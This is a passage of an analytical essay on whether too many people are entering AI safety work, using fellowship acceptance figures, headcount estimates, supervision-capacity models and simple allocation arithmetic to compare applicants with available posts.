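The total also depends heavily on who qualifies. The list includes 25 people at OpenAI. According to Mentat's summary of the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate of about 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies, including about 200 at OpenAI. Olson probably used a broader definition.

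### The queue for fellowships

Researchers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of training under a mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) publishes the most detailed figures. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the organisation's largest programme so far, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks and has 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows what happened the following summer:

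| Stage, summer 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 |
| Received an invitation to a test or interview | 519 |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

The final figure for 2026 is 5.7% of applicants, which is probably best compared with the 2025 rate of about 7% among people who completed every stage. The 4.3% figure for 2025 includes unfinished applications, which the 2026 count leaves out, so the rise from 4.3% to 5.7% doesn't mean that MATS had become easier to enter. The 63 people who made a mentor's list without receiving an offer went on a waiting list.

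Other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Staff at one fellowship guess that acceptance rates have stayed roughly constant for two years because places grew along with interest. Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

That guess is consistent with the long fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33%, since much of the fall could have happened earlier. However, a stable acceptance rate is weak evidence about the job market. If places and applications both double, the rate stays the same while twice as many graduates start looking for work.

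### Graduates and new posts

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If the field grew by another 40% from its 2025 size, it would add about 440 jobs, or roughly one for every five graduates.

This ratio probably overstates the gap. If the true headcount is 50–100% higher than the estimate, the same growth rate would add 660–880 posts instead of 440. And if a tenth of a field of 1,100 people leave their jobs each year, another 110 posts need refilling.

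Job advertisements also suggest more openings than the headcount implies. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the organisation's job board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, or about 1,260 in 2024 as a whole. Some of these roles replaced people who had left, and others would have been useful mainly as preparation for later safety work. 80,000 Hours also got better at finding vacancies, so the rise in listings may exaggerate the growth in jobs.

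Some fellowship graduates aren't looking for a job yet. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, including 11.1% who did one afterwards. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which delays their job search, although fellows from earlier rounds are finishing their extensions in the meantime.

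The number of graduates per post changes a lot under different assumptions:

| | Few posts | Simple comparison | Many posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows looking for a post | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1,780 |
| Posts available | 280 | 440 | 1,100 |
| Fellows per post | 9 | 5 | 1.6 |

The first column uses the slower growth rates and ignores turnover. The last column assumes that the field is twice as large as the headcount, grows by 40% and loses 10% of its staff. It also assumes that 11% of 2,000 graduates go on to another fellowship. The true ratio could lie anywhere in this range, but graduates outnumber jobs even under the most generous assumptions.

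New graduates can't fill all of those posts. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority, so the share open to newcomers may be higher. A year earlier, 80,000 Hours had found less of a tilt towards senior roles, with most jobs aimed at people with one to nine years of experience. But it also found few entry-level jobs, and many fellows are early in their careers.

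Fellowship application totals overstate how many different people apply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) shows that about 26% of applicants for its summer 2026 programme had applied before. Many people also apply to several programmes, and someone who applies to five and joins one adds four rejections to the totals. These extra applications make the field look more popular than it is, but they don't change the number of graduates per post.

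### Where earlier fellows went

Most earlier fellows seem to have found work in AI safety. Clay estimates that about 80% of fellowship alumni still work in the field, and Zurek cites the same percentage for people who went through MATS before 2025. These figures could hardly be so high if the field had been turning away four out of five graduates for years.

Clay's 80% is a rough estimate, which he calls directional. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and made quick judgements with help from AI tools. He could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may have been less likely to mention it. He also estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where they might be speeding up the development of technology that their former mentors worry about.

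The bigger problem is that these figures describe smaller classes. More than three times as many fellows are expected to finish in 2026 as Clay traced in total. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a year, when its estimated total in 2025 was 1,100. Either that estimate leaves out many people, a smaller share of this year's fellows will stay, or many will stay without an ordinary job, for example on extensions and grants.

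Fellowships may also help people compete for jobs without making them much better at the work. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026) describes an opt-in survey of 123 alumni, who most often credited the programme with improving their connections and résumés, not directly with developing their skills. Better connections can help employers recognise good candidates, but if every applicant has done a fellowship, another credential mostly changes who gets the job.

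### Why posts stay empty beside long queues

In 2026 one organisation received 670 applications for a single post running special projects. Others receive hundreds and still leave posts open for months.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with enough money look for people who can choose their own projects and work alone from the start.

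These employers also fear hiring the wrong person, because correcting a beginner's mistakes takes time, which they are short of. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give less weight to interviews, qualifications and even publications. A fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for three months, but some employers found even this too short to tell who could work without close supervision.

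The interviews give impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose whom to approach. MATS also stands to benefit from the finding, since it offers employers the extended period to assess newcomers that they say they need. Still, Open Philanthropy described a similar shortage of training capacity after its 2018 hiring round, which makes the account more credible.

Here is how a fixed number of supervisors limits hiring. Suppose a field has 200 people who can supervise newcomers, each of them can handle two at a time, and a newcomer needs two years of supervision. The field can supervise 400 newcomers at once, so it can take on 200 a year:

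| Change | Newcomers the field can take on each year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Twice as many applicants | 200 |
| Twice as much money for junior salaries | 200 |
| Each supervisor can handle 10% more | 220 |
| Fifty more supervisors | 250 |
| Newcomers need 18 months of supervision | 267 |

The 10% is realistic for one kind of help. The median mentor in an earlier MATS programme reported accomplishing 10% more because of its research managers, who help fellows plan projects and get past obstacles. Training more supervisors is slow. If one in five of this year's 200 newcomers becomes a supervisor after two years, that will add 40 supervisors. Experienced recruits who can supervise others raise the limit much sooner, which partly explains why employers prefer them.

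The number of people volunteering to mentor seems to contradict all this. MATS expected to have only 80 places in its winter 2024–25 programme, but 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows. For its winter 2026 programme, MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants.

Mentoring a fellow takes far less time than managing an employee, which probably explains why fellowships can grow much faster than the number of junior jobs, even when the same senior people are involved in both. The minimum at MATS is an hour a week for 12 weeks, or 12 hours in total. A new employee who needs three hours of a manager's time a week for two years takes about 300 hours.

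Headcount rules, as well as limited supervision, kept some posts unfilled. Some larger organisations told MATS that they could have absorbed more people if their own rules had allowed it.

### The people organisations can't find

Many of the empty posts are for research managers and senior operations staff rather than junior researchers. Zurek found that research managers are particularly scarce, though they don't need to be great researchers themselves. Senior operations staff run finances, recruitment and daily administration. A good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, so leaving that post empty may hold up several other hires.

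Employers usually want operations leaders who have experience and share the field's aims, but according to Zurek, they mostly find junior candidates who share the aims and senior candidates who don't. The training programmes do little to help, because most select for research skills. Organisers of university AI safety groups would be natural recruits for this work, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better.

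Grantmakers are scarce too, as Coefficient Giving's hiring appeal in May showed. Zurek cites an estimate of 30–60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Zurek suspects that growing much faster could lower the quality of their work.

Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on the few organisations that publish a lot about hiring, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. One reader also rejected Zurek's claim that almost no pools of experienced movement-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism. The reader pointed out that environmental groups, trade unions and religious movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, so perhaps AI safety groups were looking in the wrong places.

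Interviews in 2026 with 18 professionals trying to enter the field support that suspicion. They had about 15 years of experience on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and operations. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

The interviewers also spoke to seven leaders and recruiters in the field. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. Three organisations had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Other recruiters described candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés, or who had impressive careers but didn't do good work in a trial. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

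Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so the group may include an unusual number of frustrated applicants. Their accounts are good evidence that hiring can be slow and confusing, but they don't establish how many of the 18 would have done the jobs well.

### Overshoot or something else?

Organisations can't fill most of their posts quickly, so AI safety as a whole has not attracted too many people. But more people are training for junior research than the field can supervise, and some of them would probably do more good elsewhere.

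A skills mismatch explains why a field can have many junior researchers looking for jobs but no head of operations. It explains less well why experienced operations staff also fail to get hired, or why many fellowships leave places unfilled despite thousands of applications. Training more generalists will help only if employers can recognise the good ones.

There is fairly strong evidence that programs often can't predict which applicants will do well. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) studied a coding test used in three application rounds. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70–78% of the time. But among those who joined, scores had almost no relationship with the ratings their mentors later gave them (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement).

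The test may be better than it looks, because people who got in with low scores must usually have had other strengths, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The rest of the application was only moderately informative. MATS (2026) found that everything it knew about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds, with fewer than 60 fellows analysed in each. A programme that chooses among hundreds of plausible applicants on this basis will reject some who would have done better than those it admits.

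Better selection would still leave most applicants without a place. If a fellowship has 120 places and 2,200 applicants, even perfect selection changes only who gets in, not how many. Better selection would add people to the field only where organisations leave places empty because they can't tell who is good enough.

The capacity limit best explains the shortage of junior jobs, because it accounts for employers who have money but still won't hire beginners. It also means that, as in the two-cause model, the popularity of AI safety leads more people to choose the field than it can absorb, even if everyone beyond the limit is talented.

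An overshoot of this kind does less harm than the one in petroleum engineering. Fellows train for three months, whereas petroleum students studied for four years. If half of 2,250 fellows then found no job in the field, their training would have taken about 280 years of work in total. Fellows also produce some research and learn skills that other employers want. The loss is larger for people who left a secure job or spent a year applying.

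Programmes have started to respond to the shortage of other skills. MATS (2026) added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and moved from two rounds a year to three. The new track may supply some of the missing leaders, but the third round will produce more junior researchers, who will compete for much the same jobs unless the number of supervisors grows too.

### Did the standard of fellows rise or fall?

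If fellowships had expanded by admitting weaker applicants, the queue of graduates would partly reflect lower standards. In late 2025 a critic from another organisation argued that the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several rounds. The critic claimed that half of the fellows couldn't really explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

MATS staff replied that the bar had risen every year, citing coding scores, mentors' ratings and the jobs fellows later got. They thought the critic was wrong about the half. They agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine-learning experiments well and that fellows spent less time on broad strategy, but they considered this an improvement. The critic thought it had made the programme better at supplying AI companies with researchers than at finding people who could lead the field.

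MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) compared mentors' ratings over four rounds. The averages were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10, and the share of fellows rated 8 or above was 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The average rating was nearly flat until a modest rise in the last round, which is evidence against both a steep decline and steady improvement.

The ratings can't settle the dispute, because the two sides want different things from fellows and the mentors changed over time. Mentors scored knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims separately from research skill, but fellows who did well on one score usually did well on all of them. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments may also rate their strategic understanding more highly.

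The falling acceptance rate doesn't show whether later fellows are as good as earlier ones either. When many more people apply, a programme can choose those who do best on its tests, but the coding results show that test performance may be a poor guide to the quality of their research. If later fellows are roughly as good, the main reason to expect less from each extra fellow is the lack of supervisors and posts.

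### What AI tools do to junior posts

The people MATS interviewed expected AI to make experience more valuable. Some teams at leading companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build whole software features. Senior engineers could see when the agents had designed something badly and tell them how to fix it. Junior engineers more often accepted poor code, which someone then had to rewrite.

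Technical organisations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, which many fellows have trained to do. But organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and most expected people who could open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on hiring had come true, and its author replied that MATS had not formally checked. Employers may be no better at predicting their own needs than the government was at predicting the demand for petroleum engineers. AI has also improved quickly since the interviews, so junior work could change sooner than employers expected.

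AI tools could in principle make more room for newcomers by answering routine questions and catching simple errors. Each of the 200 supervisors in the earlier example might then manage three people instead of two, and the field could take on 300 newcomers a year. But a supervisor whose AI agents do the work of two juniors may decide not to hire any. The interviews suggest that this second effect will be stronger.

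If organisations stop hiring juniors, they will later have fewer experienced people, unless they can keep recruiting them from other fields. An organisation that trains a beginner bears the cost, but much of the benefit goes to whichever organisation employs that person five years later. So each may sensibly wait for others to train juniors, even though all of them complain about the shortage of senior staff.

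### Starting years of training now

Someone who began a five-year doctorate this autumn would finish in 2031, and by then AI may have taken over much of the research they trained for. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

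The forecast relies heavily on an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR put the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the extra speed. Most of the tests behind the estimate had clear goals and checkable answers, whereas AI safety employers are most short of people with good judgement about what to study.

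These forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for a related milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. In August he still gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A student who takes the November forecast seriously should expect it to change several times before they graduate.

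Suppose a newcomer could do one unit of good a year by starting work now, or three units a year after five years of training. If human research stops being useful after two years, starting now produces two units and training produces none. Training produces more only if human research stays useful for more than seven and a half years.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that human research stops being useful after two years and a 40% chance that it stays useful for thirty. Starting now produces 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2 units on average, and training produces 0.4 × 3 × 25 = 30. So even someone who thinks the short timeline is more likely may do better by training first, because a long career leaves much more time to use the training.

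The answer changes if work in the next two years matters much more than later work. If AI is about to take over research, each year of safety work before then might be worth many ordinary years. In this example, starting now is better if a year of work on the short timeline is worth more than 15 times as much as a year on the long one. Some people in AI safety would accept a figure that high, and others would think it far too precise to base a career on.

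The comparison also makes training look more rigid than it is. Doctoral students can do useful research before they finish and can leave if the forecast comes true, while people who start work now keep learning. A program that produces nothing useful until its final year is much riskier than one whose students can publish safety research in their first year.

But thousands of people are reading the same forecast. If most of them choose three-month fellowships over longer training and AI progress then slows, by 2031 the field will have even more people competing for junior posts and too few who can supervise them.

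## When crowding into one cause helps

Crowding into one cause may still be better than spreading out. The two-cause model assumed that each newcomer adds a little less than the one before, but in a very young field each may add more. Early researchers have nobody to check their work, no shared methods and no journal suited to their field, and every new colleague helps with all three problems.

### Critical mass

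Suppose a cause with n people produces 100 × n² / (n² + 2,500) units of good. On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve, which starts almost flat, climbs steeply and then levels off. The first person adds 0.04 units, the thirtieth 1.3 and the hundredth 0.3. If two causes both follow this curve, the best way to divide people between them depends on how many there are:

| People in total | Good done if all join one cause | Good done if they split evenly |
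|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 39.0 | 27.6 |
| 60 | 59.0 | 52.9 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| 200 | 94.1 | 160.0 |

A group of up to about 70 people does better by crowding into one cause, but it may not end up doing so if people switch causes one at a time. If 60 people have already split evenly, anyone who switches alone slightly lowers the total, so everyone stays put and the group achieves about a tenth less than it could have.

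Single-player reasoning can keep a good cause empty. Suppose each person could do 0.5 units of good elsewhere, and each of the first six people to join the cause would add less than that. Newcomers who check the headcount would stay away, even though 60 people who joined together would produce 59 units, compared with 30 elsewhere. A published ranking that sends all 60 at once would solve this problem. The best number is 80, and a ranking that sends 200 people does harm, because they produce 94 units there and would have produced 100 elsewhere.

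### Evidence from research groups and fields

The best evidence for critical mass comes from university research groups. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) argue that a group's quality depends more on how its members work together than on their average ability. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) defines the two thresholds in their theory. The lower critical mass is the smallest size at which a group remains viable. Above the upper critical mass, adding staff no longer raises quality per person by much.

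For British statistics and operational research, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) puts the two group-size thresholds at 9 and 18 people. About a quarter of the groups in the 2008 national research assessment were below the lower threshold, and only five of 29 were above the upper one.

In a simplified version of the theory, quality per person rises in proportion to group size up to eighteen people and then stays flat. Thirty-six researchers in four groups of nine would produce half as much as the same people in two groups of eighteen, and merging those two groups would add nothing. Kenna and Berche therefore recommend supporting medium-sized groups over large ones.

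Good groups may also be large because their quality attracts staff and money, rather than good because they are large. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same theory, discusses this possibility. It also acknowledges that several citation analyses found no sign of critical mass, and that in one subject the threshold may be only one or two people.

Returns in whole fields seem to rise much less. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) finds that papers per author increase very weakly as physics, mathematics and economics gain authors. In one of its estimates, papers grow as the number of authors to the power 1.09, so doubling the authors raises papers per author by about 7%. A rough estimate for patents is that doubling the inventors raises patents per inventor by about 1%. These figures count papers and patents but don't measure whether the later ones are as valuable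 as the earlier ones.

Citation data give a more favourable picture of crowding. Ronda-Pupo and Katz (2015), in *The Scaling Relationship between Citation-Based Performance and Scientific Collaboration in Natural Sciences*, analysed 829,924 articles. When a subfield had twice as many collaborative papers, those papers received 2.3 times as many citations in total. Citations to single-author papers less than doubled. But a larger subfield also has more people to cite its papers, so audience size may explain part of the increase.

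Larger fields make it easier to find colleagues, but more people can't give a field critical mass if there is nothing to discover. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) reports that links between co-authors grew faster than the number of authors in virtually every field studied. The exception was cold fusion, a supposed form of room-temperature nuclear fusion that other laboratories could not reliably reproduce.

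This evidence supports concentrating people in teams of perhaps ten or twenty, but gives little reason to expect increasing returns in a field of hundreds. AI safety had about 600 technical researchers in 2025, so newcomers who hope to benefit from critical mass would do better to look for a promising subtopic that only a handful of people study.

### A better best candidate

A crowd can help even when it doesn't add a single worker. If an organisation has one post and more people apply, the best applicant will probably be better. When ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.)

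Employers can't see ability directly, so they choose whoever scores best on their tests and interviews. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the expected performance of the top scorer is the figure for a perfect test multiplied by the correlation between the two:

| Applicants | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
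| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.77 |

Going from 100 applicants to 1,000 raises the performance of the person hired by 0.73 standard deviations if the test predicts performance perfectly, but by only 0.15 if the test's correlation with performance is 0.2. An employer with ten applicants and a fairly good test does as well as one with ten thousand applicants and a poor test. For many employers, improving the test will therefore help more than attracting more applicants.

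In the three rounds, MATS's application data had correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51 with mentors' ratings, calculated from MATS's figures on how much of the variation in ratings the data explained. With correlations of that size, having ten times as many applicants would improve the best choice by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The true correlations could be higher, because MATS could rate only the people it admitted, or lower, because a model fitted to a few dozen people tends to look more accurate than it is.

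Programmes that fill many places also benefit from more applicants. If the number of applicants for 120 places doubles from 1,100 to 2,200, the average ability of those admitted rises by about 0.3 standard deviations under perfect selection. If the correlation between assessed and actual ability is 0.5, the gain is half that. The gains would be larger if a few people were far better than everyone else, as they may be in research.

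### What the applications cost

If the 670 people who applied for one special projects post in 2026 each spent three hours on their application, they used about 2,000 hours, or one working year. With only 67 applicants, the total would have been about 200 hours. If assessment scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the larger pool raises the hire's expected performance by about 0.38 standard deviations.

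If the new employee stays for three years, the extra applications justify the time they take as long as one standard deviation of ability is worth at least 80% of what a typical applicant produces in a year. That seems plausible for a demanding job, but less so for a routine one. The extra applications are harder to justify if the job lasts only a year or if the employer gives everyone a long test before the first cut. Spending ten minutes on each of 670 applications also takes the employer about 112 hours, often from experienced staff who are already scarce.

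Fellowship applications take less time per place. Pivotal, whose fellowship accepts roughly 3.5% of applicants, estimates that most need two to four hours to apply. At three hours each, applicants spend a combined total of about 86 hours per place, roughly two working weeks, for a programme that lasts several months.

### When one person should apply

Pivotal published a calculator for people who wonder whether such long odds are worth the trouble. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the expected gain works out as:

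chance of acceptance × (pay and expenses + other benefits − value of the alternative) + information gained − cost of applying

The other benefits include contacts, mentoring and the good that the applicant expects to do. The information is what people learn about their prospects even from a rejection, which Pivotal values at £10. It gives two fictional examples:

| | Undergraduate | Early-career professional |
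|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% |
| Pay and expenses | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Other benefits | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Value of the alternative | £3,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 |
| Expected gain | £180 | −£20 |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.6% | 11.3% |

The undergraduate should apply despite the worse odds, because taking the place would mean giving up only £3,000 of part-time work. The professional should apply only if circumstances change. Finishing in two hours instead of three would turn the £20 loss into a £40 gain, and a senior place, which pays £2,000 more, would raise the gain to £180. Pivotal expects applicants to find their own chance of acceptance the hardest input to judge. But it thinks most of a place's value comes from the other benefits, which are also very hard to estimate. Without those benefits, the professional would turn down an offer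 from Pivotal.

One reader objected that applicants' chances vary widely around the average acceptance rate. For example, if the overall rate is 3.5% and one applicant in twenty has a 50% chance, the other nineteen have only about 1% each. At 1%, the undergraduate would still gain £55, but the professional would lose £155. The reader also pointed out that many people would otherwise spend the time on another application that might offer better odds or at least some feedback. Pivotal answered that what applicants would do during the fellowship matters much more than how they would spend a few hours before it.

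A larger problem is that the calculator uses single-player reasoning. The number of places is fixed, so an applicant who gets in displaces someone else. If that person would have gained just as much and been just as useful, the undergraduate's application costs the group £70 (£80 of time minus £10 of information). The application helps the group only if the undergraduate is better than the person displaced by enough to outweigh that cost, or if Pivotal would otherwise have left the place empty. If thousands of people follow this formula, they can send in too many applications as a group even when each person has applied it correctly.

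### Safety staff as a share of AI companies' staff

A cause can have more applicants than jobs and still need more people working on it. Suppose an extra person could do 10 units of good a year in a cause and 5 elsewhere, but its organisations can hire only 200 of this year's 600 applicants. The other 400 would also do more good in this cause than elsewhere, but there are no jobs for them. One more applicant adds almost nothing, whereas someone who creates one more job adds 5 units a year, because whoever fills it does 10 units of good instead of 5.

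People who think AI safety is badly understaffed often compare its staffing with that of the companies building AI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people who worked there. xAI reportedly had a safety team of two or three.

The companies have grown quickly since. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to its registration filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mentat also mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during the year. If the four companies together reached 22,000 employees, they would need about 750 safety staff to keep the share at 3.4%.

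Total staff is a poor measure of the effort spent making AI more capable, because many employees sell products or help customers use them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March, while research made up 12% and 7%, respectively. If a tenth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, including all the safety staff, about a third of the researchers would work on safety. This is only an illustration, because vacancies don't show who already works at a company, and many engineers outside research also make models more capable.

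Comparing the companies is difficult too. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI companies, warns that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted as AI staff. In July, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger will make it harder for anyone repeating Olson's count to decide whom to include. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead measures safety's share of the companies' publications, but its author doubts that this shows much about how seriously the companies take safety.

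Even an accurate percentage wouldn't be enough to determine how many safety researchers the world needs, because that depends on what one more researcher could achieve. The low percentage makes it plausible that too few people work on AI safety, and it strengthens the case for creating jobs and training supervisors, but it gives an applicant no reason to expect to get one of the existing jobs.

### People who are turned away

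Rejected applicants may still do some good for the cause. A lawyer who studies AI risk for three months but fails to find a job in the field may join a government department and later write better rules for AI companies. A 1% increase in the lawyer's usefulness over a thirty-year career would make up for the three months of study.

People outside safety jobs can influence the debate. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Newton (2026) says in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post received 159 million views and brought the danger that AI might destroy humanity to the centre of public conversation. But very few resignations attract that much attention, and Coxon's earlier work may have helped make AI more powerful. A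 researcher who is rejected for safety jobs and takes a job like Coxon's could do more harm than good.

Hardly anyone has studied where rejected applicants go. Pivotal says it sometimes refers them to other programmes, and about a quarter of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before. Neither fact shows what happens to those who give up. Clay's survey of careers covered people who had completed fellowships, and they probably had better prospects in the field from the start than rejected applicants did.

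A fellowship could learn more about this by contacting the people on its waiting list a few years later. The 63 people who narrowly missed a place at MATS in summer 2026 were probably similar to the weakest of the 126 who received offers. If most of them are doing useful related work by 2029, competition for places will have wasted less talent than the number of rejections suggests. The time they spent trying to enter the field was largely lost if most have left it and say the attempt taught them little.

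## Ways to spread people across causes

People who spend a year applying to a crowded field and then give up would have done better to choose another cause at the start. To spread people out in advance, a group has to decide how many people each cause needs and who should go where. Most proposed remedies help with only one of these decisions.

### Setting a target for each cause

The portfolio approach means asking first how a whole group should be spread over its options, then which move brings it closer to that. 80,000 Hours describes three steps. People list the best opportunities open to the group, work out the ideal number of people for each, and then choose the move that would do most to bring the group closer to those numbers. It offers a tentative split for a group whose members agree completely about priorities. For 3,000 people, it would look like this:

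| Area | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% | 1,200 |
| The next one or two | 23% | 690 |
| Research into which problems matter most | 12% | 360 |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% | 450 |
| Areas with a high chance of success | 10% | 300 |

Diminishing returns are one reason to spread out. Another is that discoveries are worth more in a group, because someone who finds a promising new cause can tell thousands of others about it. 80,000 Hours would therefore put 5–30% of the group's effort into finding things out, or 150 to 900 people out of 3,000, and guesses that the actual number is lower.

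80,000 Hours warns that these figures could easily move by ten percentage points or more, so the 300 people in the last row could be 600 or none. The split also assumes that each area can absorb about the same number of people. A newcomer also needs to know how many people already work in each area, and even the best count of AI safety staff may be too low by half or more.

A target also doesn't show who should move. If 400 people read that an area is 100 people short and all of them join, it ends up with 300 too many. The market-entry games suggested that publishing the number is still better than publishing only a ranking.

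### Comparative advantage

Suppose a charity needs one engineer and one head of operations, and Ana and Ben are the only candidates. This is how much good each would do in a year:

| | Engineering | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is a better engineer than Ben, and she is better at engineering than at operations. But if Ana takes the engineering job, Ben has to run operations, and together they do 10 units of good. If they swap, they do 13, because Ana does 1 unit less good and Ben does 4 units more. Ana therefore has a comparative advantage in operations.

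This reasoning matters only when posts are limited. If the charity could use two engineers equally well and had no particular need for a head of operations, both should be engineers, for a total of 14 units. It also depends on whether Ben is willing to move. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that comparative advantage may stop mattering if other people don't respond to your choice. If Ben will take the operations job whatever happens, Ana should be the engineer, because otherwise nobody will be.

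80,000 Hours used this method in its early days. Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and help fund it. They thought Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive.

Two people who know each other can make that comparison fairly easily, but thousands of strangers would need to know how good everyone is at every job. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how you compare with the other candidates and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the post. It also recommends surveys of which skills are scarce. These help, but a survey showing a shortage of operations staff is another signal that many people receive, and hundreds of engineers may retrain because of it.

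### Choosing at random

When people know little about one another, they can choose at random. In the two-cause model, the best split sent 300 of the 400 newcomers to A and 100 to B. Suppose each newcomer tosses two coins and joins B only if both land heads. Each then has a 75% chance of joining A, so 300 join it on average. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 9, so about 95% of the time between 283 and 317 people will join A. If A has exactly 300 useful places, an average of three or four people will find none left, compared with 100 when all 400 followed the headcounts.

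This solves the problem of simultaneous choice without any communication, but the newcomers must know how many others are choosing. The right chance of joining A is 300 divided by that number. If everyone assumes 400 and uses 75%, a wrong assumption does far more damage than bad luck:

| Actual number of newcomers | Average number who join A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 225 | 75 places empty |
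| 400 | 300 | About right |
| 440 | 330 | 30 people too many |
| 800 | 600 | 300 people too many |

Mistakes matter less when people make different ones. Suppose there are 400 newcomers. Half think there are 300 and always join A, while the other half think there are 500 and each join A with a 60% chance. About 320 people would then join A, compared with all 400 if everyone thought there were 300.

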